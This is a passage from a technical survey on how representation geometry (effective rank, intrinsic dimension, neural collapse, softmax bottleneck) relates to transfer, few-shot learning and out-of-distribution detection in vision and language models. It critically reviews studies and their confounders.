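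VICReg and similar methods apply their penalties after the projector. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *SADL* how the encoder can degrade despite these penalties. They studied two systems that learn simulated control tasks from images. At the start of training, nearly all of the encoder's output was a component shared by every input, and differences between inputs made up about 0.01% of its energy (the sum of squared activations). The projector subtracts the average of each batch, so no penalty computed after it can detect or correct the shared component. SADL adds a penalty directly on the encoder when its outputs vary too little to support what the projector's outputs require.

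In matched comparisons after one pass through the data, this penalty raised the encoder's effective rank from about 15 to 52. Control success rose from 32% to 65% in one system and from 46% to 95% in the other. The gains on images were much smaller:

| Dataset | Without SADL | With SADL | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 90.19 ± 0.26 | 91.04 ± 0.22 | 3 |
| ImageNet-LT | 22.51 ± 0.46 | 22.92 ± 0.07 | 3 |
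| CIFAR-10 | 78.38 ± 0.16 | 78.75 ± 0.47 | 5 |

Sun and colleagues say that their CIFAR-10 gain is within the variation between seeds. The ImageNet-LT gain is also smaller than the baseline's standard deviation.

The comparison shows that SADL helps with control, but not that higher rank is the reason, because SADL also removes the shared component. The timing suggests that this removal matters a great deal. In one system, a quarter of the way through the first pass, differences between inputs already made up 96% of the encoder's energy and success had reached 83%, while effective rank was still 29. By the end of the pass, rank had risen to 52 and success to 95%.

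The same experiments also show that well-spread representations are not always useful. Sun and colleagues tried another penalty that spreads the encoder's outputs, the MCR² expansion term, at eight strengths. Five of the 24 runs had well-spread outputs but control success below 30%. When they trained one system without any penalty, all ten runs collapsed completely, but the measured effective rank was 69, higher than in the runs that did not collapse. The remaining differences between the representations of different inputs were so small that the effective rank reflected numerical noise. Effective rank ignores overall scale, so a separate check is needed to confirm that the representations vary at all.

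### The best size depends on the amount of data

More directions also give a probe more weights to estimate. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this trade-off in a simple model of pretraining. The learner finds the principal components of $n_u$ unlabelled inputs, keeps the first $m$, and fits a linear regression to $n_l$ separate labelled examples. In each dataset, one direction has variance $\lambda > 1$ and all the others have variance 1.

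Keeping few components can discard part of the signal, while keeping many amplifies noise. In the limit of large samples and dimensions, the noise contributes to the error in proportion to

$$\frac{\min(m/n_l,\,1)}{\lvert m/n_l - 1\rvert}$$

With 1,000 labelled examples, this factor is about 3.3 if the learner uses all 768 numbers in a representation and 0.11 if it keeps only 100. The factor is infinite when $m$ equals $n_l$ and falls again as $m$ grows beyond $n_l$. A penalty on large weights would reduce the problem.

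Whether the learner can safely discard components depends on how much unlabelled data it has. Suppose there are $n_u$ unlabelled inputs with $p$ coordinates each, and the variance along one direction is $\lambda$ times the variance along any other. The first principal component contains information about that high-variance direction only if $p/n_u < (\lambda-1)^2$. If $\lambda$ is 3 and there are as many unlabelled inputs as coordinates, the squared cosine between the component and the high-variance direction is 0.5. With ten times as many inputs, it is 0.93.

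When a task depends on the high-variance direction, keeping few components works best if unlabelled data is plentiful and labels are few. With little data of either kind, or with many labels, it is better to keep nearly all of them. Noisier labels favour keeping fewer components, and tasks that depend on other directions favour keeping more. Njaradi and colleagues found similar patterns in autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs, and in Pythia language models, but they didn't test vision encoders. With only about 100 labelled examples, the Pythia models again did best with many components, which Njaradi and colleagues attribute to a weak match between the task and the high-variance directions.

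The theory concerns how much of a single representation to keep, so it doesn't imply that encoders with a lower effective rank are better. A user with few labels can discard directions from a high-rank encoder but can't recover directions that a collapsed encoder has lost. The theory does suggest that effective rank should predict transfer less well when labels are scarce, because RankMe assumes that probes don't overfit, and they are most likely to overfit then.

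Garrido and colleagues' fine-tuning results fit this expectation. In two sweeps, the models selected using RankMe scored 0 and 0.8 points below the best model when fine-tuned with 10% of ImageNet's labels, and 1.0 and 3.7 points below with 1%. In the sweep with the 3.7-point loss, selecting by linear-probe accuracy on the full dataset also lost 3.3 points, so most of the loss wasn't specific to rank.

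## Does a lower intrinsic dimension predict better transfer?

A fixed number of examples covers a low-dimensional set more densely than a high-dimensional one. If 100 points lie at random on a line one unit long, a new point is typically about 0.005 units from its nearest neighbour. If they lie at random in a ten-dimensional cube with sides one unit long, that distance is typically more than half a unit. A close neighbour is usually a better guide to a new input's label than a distant one, so learning from a representation with a lower intrinsic dimension should take fewer labelled examples.

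### From distances to a bound on error

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, turn this idea into a bound. Suppose a network $f$ gives the right answer for every training example. Let $F(x)$ be the correct answer for a new input $x$, and let $\hat x$ be the nearest training example. Because $f(\hat x) = F(\hat x)$,

$$|f(x)-F(x)| \le |f(x)-f(\hat x)| + |F(\hat x)-F(x)| \le (K_f+K_F)\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert$$

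The constants $K_f$ and $K_F$ limit how fast the network's output and the correct answer can change with distance. If $N$ training points lie at random on a $d$-dimensional manifold, the typical distance to the nearest one shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$. So if the loss also changes at a limited rate, the average test loss is at most

$$C\,N^{-1/d}$$

for some constant $C$. Bahri and colleagues had already derived this for the dimension of the input data in 2021. Konz and Mazurowski derive a counterpart in which $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the representations in the final hidden layer.

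For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, $N^{-1/d}$ is 0.25 when $d$ is 10 and 0.50 when $d$ is 20. Halving it takes about a thousand times as much data ($2^{10}$) when $d$ is 10 and about a million times as much ($2^{20}$) when $d$ is 20.

We can't use the bound to tell which of two real models is better, because it is only an upper limit and $C$ can differ between models. An encoder with $d = 10$ and $C = 3$ has a limit of 0.75, which is worse than the 0.50 for an encoder with $d = 20$ and $C = 1$. An encoder that gives every image the same output has dimension zero but is useless. The theorem excludes this encoder by assuming a perfect fit to the training labels, but estimating the dimension doesn't show whether that assumption holds.

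The theorem also applies poorly to linear probes, which generally misclassify some of their training images. Probes combine information from all the examples, while the bound uses only the nearest one. If the correct answer is an exact linear function of $d$ numbers, $d+1$ examples are normally enough to determine it everywhere.

In *Representation Gap*, Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues (2026) prove an exact law for the average squared distance from a point on the data manifold to the nearest output a generative model can produce. With $n$ training examples, this average approaches $J/n^{2/d}$, where $J$ depends on the shape of the manifold and how the data are distributed over it. For prediction error, they too have only bounds.

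Konz and Mazurowski tested their bound with six convolutional networks on 11 datasets, seven of them medical scans. Each task had two classes and between 500 and 1,750 training images. Test loss usually rose with the TwoNN dimension of the final hidden layer. But the comparison mixes datasets, and an easy dataset could lower both the dimension and the loss, so it is little help in choosing an encoder for a given task.

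The same experiments show how much the constant can matter. The networks did much worse on medical scans than on ordinary pictures, even with similar data dimensions and the same number of training images. Konz and Mazurowski suggest this is because two scans can look almost alike and still have different labels. Their measure of this, the largest difference in label per unit of distance between images, was about 2.5 times higher for the medical datasets. With 1,750 training images, a constant 2.5 times larger would cancel the benefit of lowering the dimension from 10 to 4.5.

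### IdEst on 33 pretrained models

Mordacq and colleagues provide a more direct test by comparing 33 encoders on the same task. The encoders come from 14 training methods, including several that match images with text. Their estimate of each encoder's intrinsic dimension, called IdEst, uses spanning trees on up to 50,000 images.

Models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to have more accurate linear probes on ImageNet, the scene dataset SUN397 and two collections of species photographs, iNat-18 and iNat-21. Spearman's rho was about −0.8 and Kendall's tau about −0.6, so in roughly four out of five pairs of models, the one with the lower dimension had the more accurate probe.

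On ImageNet alone, rho was −0.74 for IdEst and 0.49 for RankMe. This comparison disadvantages RankMe because the models differ in architecture and width. For example, the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model had a far higher RankMe value than the large DINOv3 model but similar accuracy.

Mordacq and colleagues also measured dimension on ImageNet and compared it with probe accuracy on iNat-18, iNat-21, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The correlations remained strong, but they add little to the ImageNet result because models that do well on ImageNet tend to do well on the other datasets too. Across the 31 models whose accuracies the paper lists, the rank correlation between ImageNet and iNat-21 accuracy is 0.95, so anything that predicts the former will predict the latter almost as well.

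Model size is a likely confounder. In every family that the paper lists at several sizes, the largest model had the highest ImageNet accuracy. If larger models also have lower-dimensional representations, size could produce much of the correlation. Mordacq and colleagues don't control for size. Many of the 33 models also belong to the same families, so they aren't independent.

Vision-language models such as CLIP and EVA-CLIP deviate most from the trend. Mordacq and colleagues attribute this to the "cone effect", in which an encoder's vectors all point in similar directions. Image and text encoders start out in different cones, and training to match images with captions preserves the gap between them. Their intrinsic dimension may partly reflect this constraint instead of the quality of the image representation.

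### Choosing a training run without labels

Comparing runs of one training method on one architecture removes most differences in model size and family. Mordacq and colleagues trained pools of models with different settings and selected the model with the lowest IdEst value from each pool. The table compares these models with those selected using RankMe and LiDAR, and with the model that had the highest ImageNet accuracy. "Other" is the average over iNat-21, SUN397, CIFAR-10 and datasets of aircraft and bird photographs. All values are linear-probe accuracies in percent.

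| Pool | Test data | Best on ImageNet | RankMe | LiDAR | IdEst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 69.1 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | Other | 62.9 | 62.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| DINO, small transformer | ImageNet | 69.1 | 63.6 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| DINO, small transformer | Other | 65.5 | 63.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| I-JEPA, base transformer | ImageNet | 66.5 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 66.4 |
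| I-JEPA, base transformer | Other | 60.0 | 59.5 | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 68.4 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.6 |

IdEst did best on I-JEPA, where the model it selected was almost as accurate on ImageNet as the best in the pool. On VICReg, RankMe clearly outperformed it. Averaged over the four pools, the models selected by IdEst scored 66.3% on ImageNet, compared with 65.5% for RankMe, 65.3% for LiDAR and 68.3% for the best model in each pool.

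The other datasets are the better test of transfer, and the three metrics were nearly equal on them. The averages over three pools were 62.5% for IdEst, 62.4% for LiDAR and 62.1% for RankMe. On VICReg, RankMe beat IdEst on ImageNet but trailed it by 2.1 points on the other datasets, because the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy transferred relatively badly. Each result depends on a single selected model, so small differences could be due to chance.

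IdEst and RankMe each selected a poor model in at least one sweep that varied a single setting. In VICReg's learning-rate sweep, accuracies ranged from 62.2% to 66.5%, and IdEst selected a model with 62.3%. In I-JEPA's learning-rate sweep, accuracies ranged from 61.9% to 66.4%, and RankMe selected the worst model while IdEst selected the best.

IdEst also fell as accuracy rose during training runs of VICReg, DINO and I-JEPA. This is weaker evidence, because both changed over the course of training and could be correlated for that reason alone. In transformers, the estimate was less informative during the first ten passes through the data.

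### Local dimension, accuracy and brain recordings

In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues asked at what scale intrinsic dimension is informative. They varied the number of neighbours in the maximum-likelihood estimator and compared the estimates with ImageNet accuracy and brain recordings. Most of their models were ConvNeXts, a family of convolutional networks.

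The recordings come from eight people who viewed photographs in a scanner. For each model, Yu and colleagues reduced its representations of the same photographs to 300 principal components and trained a linear regression on them to predict activity at each point in the brain. Each model's score is the share of variance that the regression explained for new photographs. This is closer to a transfer test than ImageNet accuracy, because many of the models were trained on ImageNet and none on brain data.

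When estimated from 100 neighbours, a lower dimension correlated with higher ImageNet accuracy and better prediction of brain activity. With larger neighbourhoods, the correlations weakened, and some changed sign. Two other estimators gave the same pattern. To test whether the number of points explained this pattern, Yu and colleagues also estimated dimension within a single neighbourhood of 1,000 points. The correlations stayed negative within that neighbourhood but were weaker and less consistent for 1,000 points drawn from the whole dataset.

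The advantage of small scales is less clear for the brain data. When Yu and colleagues extended the study to other architectures, they used the number of neighbours that had given the strongest correlation with each outcome, which was 50 for ImageNet accuracy and 1,000 for brain prediction. Choosing the scale this way also tends to inflate the correlation. The main text reports a negative correlation between dimension and brain prediction, but an appendix describes it as positive for all eight participants.

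Model size is again a serious confounder. The logarithm of the number of weights correlated at −0.756 with dimension and at 0.949 with ImageNet accuracy. Even if dimension had no relationship to accuracy among models of equal size, dimension and accuracy would still correlate at −0.756 × 0.949 = −0.72. A raw correlation of about that strength is therefore no evidence that dimension predicts accuracy better than size does.

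Yu and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They suggest that larger models may do better because scale lowers the local dimension, which in turn improves generalization. The correlations fit both accounts equally well. Distinguishing between them would require models of the same size, trained on the same data, whose local dimensions differ.

### When higher dimension goes with better transfer

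Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations*, found the opposite relationship in encoders that turn a longitude and latitude into 256 or 512 numbers. Encoders whose outputs had a higher estimated dimension gave better predictions of properties such as air temperature, elevation and population density. The encoders learn from satellite images, photographs or text linked to places, and small networks then make the predictions from the frozen outputs.

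The inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, so a smooth encoder's outputs have a true dimension of at most 2. The estimates ranged from about 1 to 13 and depended heavily on the method:

| Encoder | Angle-based estimate (FisherS) | Maximum-likelihood estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SatCLIP, high resolution | 8.08 | 2.03 |
| GeoCLIP | 7.68 | 11.21 |
| SatCLIP, low resolution | 5.00 | 1.96 |
| TaxaBind | 3.33 | 9.44 |
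| SINR | 3.19 | 2.19 |
| CSP, trained on satellite images | 1.70 | 5.18 |
| CSP, trained on species photographs | 0.92 | 3.37 |

Across these seven encoders, the two columns have a rank correlation of only −0.14. Rao and colleagues used FisherS for the comparison with performance. FisherS rescales the main principal components to equal variance and measures how often two points lie in similar directions. This is closer to counting linear directions than to counting the coordinates needed to locate a point, so the positive result may reflect rank more than intrinsic dimension.

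The choice of estimator doesn't explain everything, though. Rao and colleagues also trained location encoders directly on particular tasks, such as predicting a region's wealth, and those with lower FisherS values tended to perform better. TwoNN showed the same negative relationship in the last hidden layer of the small networks trained on frozen outputs. They suggest that a general-purpose representation benefits from keeping many kinds of variation, while a network trained for one task benefits from discarding what the task doesn't need.

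Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, report similar harm from discarding too much. They measure dimension separately within each class and give more weight to the points that matter most for separating classes with a flat boundary. This "effective dimension" counts the directions in which the points spread, so it isn't an intrinsic dimension either.

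Networks of several architectures, trained on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and weight decays, all reached training accuracies above 99% and test accuracies between 88% and 95%. The networks whose classes kept a higher effective dimension had more accurate linear probes on the new categories of CIFAR-100. The participation ratio within classes gave similar results. Model size can't explain the relationship, because it held within individual architectures. But high dimension alone isn't enough, since untrained networks also have very high dimension and generalize poorly.

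Chou and colleagues then tried to predict which of two public versions of the same ImageNet model would transfer better. They used effective dimension together with "utility", which falls when classes shrink towards points. The two measures gave the same prediction for 14 of the study's 20 architectures, and that prediction was correct in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was correct in 37% of comparisons across all 20 architectures.

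This result is weaker than it looks because the measures predicted better transfer for the older version in 13 of the 14 cases, and always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons. The newer versions used different training recipes, which could have lowered both dimension and transfer without one causing the other. The predictions were also mostly wrong for the two largest vision transformers, with one of nine correct for one model and four of nine for the other.

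### A curve with dimension 1 and rank 100

The evidence for low intrinsic dimension seems to conflict with the evidence for high effective rank, but one representation can have both. Consider a closed curve on which the point at angle $t$ has the coordinates

$$\cos kt,\ \sin kt \qquad \text{for } k = 1, 2, \dots, 50$$

The single number $t$ locates a point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. If every angle is equally likely, the 100 coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1/2, so the participation ratio and effective rank are both 100.

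A linear probe on this curve can compute any weighted sum of the 100 waves. As a classifier, it can switch between two labels at up to 100 chosen places around the curve. On an ordinary circle, which has only the coordinates for $k = 1$, it can switch at most twice. Both curves have an intrinsic dimension of 1, so the bound gives the same rate of $N^{-1}$ for both, even though a linear probe can compute far more functions from the first.

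A round cloud with equal variance in 100 directions has the same effective rank as the curve, but its intrinsic dimension is 100, so even a very large dataset would leave most new points far from any example. A low intrinsic dimension therefore helps examples cover the possible inputs, while a high effective rank gives a linear probe more ways to divide those inputs.

Mordacq and colleagues propose much the same interpretation, that good encoders compress inputs onto a low-dimensional set and spread that set over many directions. The DINO run described earlier and the correlations across pretrained models both fit this interpretation.

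Across these models, IdEst isn't just another version of RankMe. If rho with ImageNet accuracy is −0.74 for IdEst and 0.49 for RankMe on the same models, the rank correlation between the two metrics can't exceed 0.22. IdEst might have been effective rank in another form, since Schulte and Rügamer found that neighbour-based estimates rise and fall with spectral entropy from layer to layer.

None of these studies varies intrinsic dimension while holding effective rank fixed, or the reverse, so the explanation remains untested. Yu and colleagues compare estimates of dimension at different scales, which doesn't separate dimension from rank. Njaradi and colleagues analyze how many principal components to keep, and Chou and colleagues measure spread within classes, so both concern linear directions. The results of Rao and colleagues fit the idea that rank helps frozen encoders, but their experiments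 change the type of training, and sometimes the estimator, along with the dimension.

Testing the explanation would also require estimation methods that can detect such a curve from the sampled points. A method like TwoNN would give a value near 1 for 10,000 random points on the curve above, because neighbours are close enough together. But if the sample is 101 evenly spaced points, all of them are exactly the same distance apart, so the curve can't be detected from the distances.

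*Symmetry without a manifold* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) shows that this problem affects trained networks. The networks learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime. An exact solution places the numbers at evenly spaced points on a curve made of the same kinds of waves. For the prime 47, one network reached perfect test accuracy, but TwoNN estimated the intrinsic dimension of its representations at 68, which is impossible in their 64-dimensional space. The estimate also grew with the width of the network. Selecting the model with the lowest estimate could therefore have meant rejecting a network that made no test errors.

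## Does collapsing each class to a point help or harm transfer?

A class has an intrinsic dimension of zero, the lowest possible, when a network gives every image in the class the same vector. Classifiers move towards this state when training continues after they label every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Compact classes might make new tasks easier to learn, but collapse erases differences between images that a new task may depend on.

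### How to measure collapse

Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, lists four properties of a collapsed classifier. The vectors in its last hidden layer move towards their class averages. These averages become equally far apart, forming a simplex, which for three classes is an equilateral triangle. The weights of the final layer line up with the averages, and the network assigns each input to the class whose average is nearest.

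NC1 measures the first property. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance of the vectors around their own class averages, and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the $K$ class averages around the overall average. Then

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{trace}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

A lower NC1 means stronger collapse. The pseudo-inverse $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ inverts $\Sigma_B$ only along the directions in which the class averages differ, so within-class variance in other directions doesn't affect NC1. Suppose two classes have averages at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and each has a variance of 0.1 along the first axis and 5 along the second. NC1 is then $\tfrac12 \times 0.1/1 = 0.05$, regardless of the variance along the second axis.

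Complete collapse also limits effective rank, because $K$ class averages span at most $K-1$ directions. If the classes are equally common and their averages form a regular simplex, the variance is the same in all of these directions, so the effective rank and the participation ratio both equal $K-1$. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this limit would be 999. A ResNet-18 has only 512 features, so collapse alone wouldn't limit its rank.

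Intrinsic-dimension estimates can miss collapse because methods like TwoNN use only ratios of distances. Shrinking every class to a tenth of its width divides NC1 by 100 but leaves the TwoNN estimate unchanged, as long as each point's two nearest neighbours belong to its own class.

### Ten classes in two groups

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, give a simple argument that collapse harms transfer. Suppose a network learns to sort ten equally common kinds of image into two groups of five, such as animals and objects, and collapses each group to a point. It outputs only two different vectors. A classifier that uses these outputs to identify the ten kinds can give only one answer for each vector, so it can be right about at most two kinds, or 20% of the images. Neither a nonlinear classifier nor more labelled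 data can raise this limit.

The argument requires new images to collapse as completely as training images, but Hui and colleagues found that they don't. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the variation within classes approached zero for training images but not for test images. Test images also collapsed much less than training images in the other combinations of architecture and dataset they tested. With more training data, test images collapsed more and training images collapsed less.

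Real networks can therefore do better than 20%, but collapse might still harm them. The team trained one network to distinguish odd from even digits, then fine-tuned it to recognize all ten. They trained another to distinguish four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal, then fine-tuned it on all eight. In both cases, networks fine-tuned from more collapsed checkpoints had lower accuracy on the finer task. But the checkpoints came from successive stages of training, so something else that changed during training could explain the decline. Fine-tuning also changes the representation, so these experiments don't test the 20% limit, which applies only to frozen outputs.

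Stopping before collapse may help only slightly. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) uses features from before collapse as a processing stage between a frozen encoder and a classifier. In eight training runs, stopping early instead of training to the end improved results on average by 0.38 percentage points with one classifier and 0.43 with another.

### Many classes from one pool

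Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse helps when a network trains on many classes. They measure it for a pair of classes with the class-distance normalized variance (CDNV):

$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_1 + \mathrm{Var}_2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the class averages, and each variance is summed over all directions. For the two classes in the earlier example, $V = (5.1+5.1)/(2 \times 4) = 1.28$.

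They first argue that if each class has enough training images, collapse on those images carries over to new images of the same class. They then treat the classes themselves as a random sample from a larger pool. Just as a network that fits enough random images tends to do well on new ones, a network that collapses enough random classes tends to collapse new classes from the same pool. The gap between training classes and new classes shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training classes.

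Finally, they show that a small $V$ on the new classes makes few-shot learning possible. With $n$ labelled examples of each of $k$ new classes, a classifier that picks the nearest class average has an expected error of at most

$$16\,(k-1)\,V\,\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)$$

This bound is loose. For five classes with five examples each, a $V$ of 0.01 guarantees only an error below 77%, while random guessing gives 80%. If each class is spherically symmetric in $p$ dimensions, the last factor becomes $1/p + 1/n$. With 256 dimensions, the bound falls to about 13%.

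Galanti and colleagues tested the theory by training convolutional networks on 5 to 60 randomly chosen classes. Networks trained on more classes collapsed those classes less, but they collapsed new classes more and did better on new five-class tasks. Adding training classes normally also adds images and variety, so collapse may not explain the better results. On most of the datasets, the new classes remained much less collapsed than the training classes.

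One of their results fits the argument that collapse harms transfer. On the Mini-ImageNet dataset, accuracy with five examples per class was 74.7% when they chose a network from the first 60 of 100 training passes, but 72.4% late in training.

### Why the arguments reach different conclusions

The theorem about new classes assumes a minimum distance between the averages of any two classes, old or new. In the ten-class example, all five kinds of animal have the same average, so this distance is zero and the bound is infinite. The example also has only two training classes, and the ten new classes are subdivisions of those two, not further draws from the same pool.

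The two teams also mean different things by "collapse" on new images. Hui and colleagues require the variation within each class to vanish for a training set of any fixed size, while Galanti and colleagues show that it becomes small as the number of images and classes grows. This partial collapse can leave enough variation for a probe to use.

*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how new classes relate to the two training classes in a two-layer network after a single training step. The step makes the network sensitive to the direction $\beta$ that separates the training classes. A new class with average input $\mu$ falls on the side given by the sign of $\beta^\top\mu$. Two new classes on opposite sides move apart as they become more similar to the training classes, while two on the same side move together. In both cases, the new classes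 become more compact, so compactness alone doesn't show whether transfer will work.

They then tested deeper networks on photographs of cars, birds, products and clothing. In 29 of 32 comparisons, new classes clustered best when the training classes came from the same domain. Adding all of ImageNet's classes had no clear advantage over adding only the related ones.

In another test, they removed new classes that the network had assigned to the same training class as another new class. On average, this raised nearest-neighbour accuracy 2.3 points more than removing the same number of classes at random. The result fits the theory, but new classes that share a training class may also look alike, so removing them might make the task easier for any encoder.

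Whether collapse appears helpful also depends on the data used to measure it. In *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a lower NC1 (more collapse) on a new task's images went with more accurate linear probes, both across models and across layers of one model. On the original training data, less collapse went with better transfer, but only up to a point. The trend ended at an NC1 of about 1 in one experiment and continued beyond 2 in another. There must be a limit, because classes in an untrained network also show little collapse, varying widely within each class but hardly differing from one another.

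Measuring NC1 on a new task requires that task's labels, and NC1 is almost a direct measure of how separable the classes are, so the first finding is not very surprising. NC1 can also mislead when it is measured on images the network has already trained on. Li and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to photographs of pets in several ways. Fine-tuning the whole network collapsed the training images the most (NC1 of 0.12) but gave the lowest test accuracy (86.3%). A linear probe left NC1 at 1.49 and reached 90.9%.

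### Collapse along only the directions that matter

Self-supervised encoders have no labels to collapse, yet they often work well with a few labelled examples. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that only the variation along the line between two class averages needs to be small. If $u$ is the unit vector along that line, $d$ the distance between the averages and $\Sigma$ the covariance of one class, the directional CDNV is

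$$\tilde V = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, u}{d^2}$$

In the earlier two-class example, $\tilde V$ is $0.1/4 = 0.025$, although the ordinary CDNV is 1.28. With enough labelled examples to locate the class averages precisely, the error of the nearest-average classifier is at most $4\tilde V$, which is 10% here. The total variation still matters when examples are scarce. With ten per class, the full bound exceeds 100% because the large variance along the second axis makes the averages hard to estimate.

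Luthra and colleagues trained encoders with four self-supervised methods. The directional CDNV fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while the ordinary CDNV usually fell only modestly. Their bound also closely followed the few-shot error of public encoders on Mini-ImageNet. But several of these encoders had trained on ImageNet, which contains Mini-ImageNet, so this part of the study tests new labels more than new kinds of image.

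Directional collapse also explains why an encoder for many tasks needs many directions. If size and shape are independent but their directions aren't perpendicular, differences in shape spread out the images of each size along the size direction, which raises $\tilde V$. For two balanced yes-or-no tasks whose class averages are equally far apart, a $\tilde V$ of 0.01 limits the cosine between their directions to 0.2. Many independent tasks therefore need many nearly perpendicular directions, but complete collapse to $K$ points leaves at most $K-1$.

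### The trade-off with detecting unfamiliar inputs

Collapse might help a network recognize that an image belongs to none of its training classes. Tight clusters leave empty space between them, and an unfamiliar image that lands there is easy to detect. This works only if the network doesn't also map unfamiliar images into the clusters.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, built networks whose encoder supplies the vectors for transfer. A penalty keeps these vectors spread out by pushing each one away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. The vectors then pass through a two-layer projector that encourages collapse. The projector's weights have a fixed simplex structure, and it scales its outputs to equal length. The whole network, including the projector, handles classification and out-of-distribution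 detection.

The team trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other datasets. Transfer error is the error of a probe trained on the new dataset's labels. For detection, they set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and reported the percentage of unfamiliar images that it also accepts, which would be 95% for a random score. The table also includes the standard networks without these changes.

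| Network | Part | NC1 | Transfer error (%) | Detection error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| VGG17 | Standard network | 0.77 | 49.5 | 94.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Standard network | 1.11 | 49.4 | 97.4 |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
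| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| ViT-Tiny | Standard network | 2.47 | 52.7 | 90.2 |

In all three networks, the projector was more collapsed than the encoder, transferred worse and detected unfamiliar images better. Detection was still poor, especially for ViT-Tiny, whose projector classified 83.2% of unfamiliar images as familiar.

The standard networks don't fit this pattern. The standard ViT-Tiny was slightly more collapsed than the projector, but it transferred as well as the encoder and was barely better at detecting unfamiliar images. The standard VGG17 and ResNet-18 were more collapsed than the corresponding encoders but worse at detection. The projector also differs from the encoder in depth and design, so collapse may not cause the trade-off.

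Variations on the VGG17 design point the same way:

| Encoder | NC1 | Transfer error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 2.18 | 41.9 |
| Without the spreading penalty | 1.31 | 44.6 |
| With batch normalization instead of group normalization | 1.40 | 52.0 |
| Trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy | 2.27 | 59.6 |

The first and last encoders have nearly the same NC1, but their transfer errors differ by almost 18 points. The choice of normalization also mattered more than the spreading penalty. A projector with one layer had almost the same NC1 as one with two (0.38 against 0.39), but its detection error was 87.4% rather than 65.1%. NC1 is therefore a poor predictor of both transfer and detection error when other parts of the design change.

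Later work also questions whether tighter classes help detection. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty that makes classes more compact. The penalty improved classification but reduced the detector's average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. The difference is small, and Ray's detector relies on the shape of each class's cloud, which extreme compactness can distort, whereas Harun and colleagues used the classifier's output scores. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse causes failures to detect simple unfamiliar inputs because it concentrates the variance in a few directions.

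Researchers also disagree about what an earlier study by Haas and colleagues found. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), it showed that representations close to collapse make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate, and that scaling vectors to equal length partly corrects this. Harun and colleagues cite the study as evidence that equal-length scaling causes collapse and thereby improves detection of unfamiliar inputs. The study's title fits Harun and colleagues' account better, because it links both neural collapse and this scaling with improved detection.

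## Does representation geometry predict the performance of language models?

A language model scores each token by the inner product $\langle w_i, h\rangle$ of the final representation $h$ and the token's row $w_i$ in the unembedding matrix $W$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The rank of $W$ can't exceed the dimension of $h$, which is a few hundred in small models, while a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

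*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) uses the bottleneck to explain a decline in the performance of the smaller models in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text collection, the Pile. In models with up to 410 million weights, the loss on text like this rises late in training, a problem known as saturation. The 160-million-weight model correctly answered 79.6% of the science questions in the SciQ dataset at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last.

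At about the same time, the singular values of $W$ in the smaller models stopped growing more even and abruptly became very uneven, so its effective rank fell. The last layer's representations also began to point in similar directions.

Godey and colleagues tested how much a narrow output layer hurts performance by freezing several larger models and training new unembedding matrices of limited rank on their representations. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. They also built tables of next-token probabilities from simple word counts. Approximating these tables took 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to halve the original error, and 10,000 to 15,000 to make it negligible.

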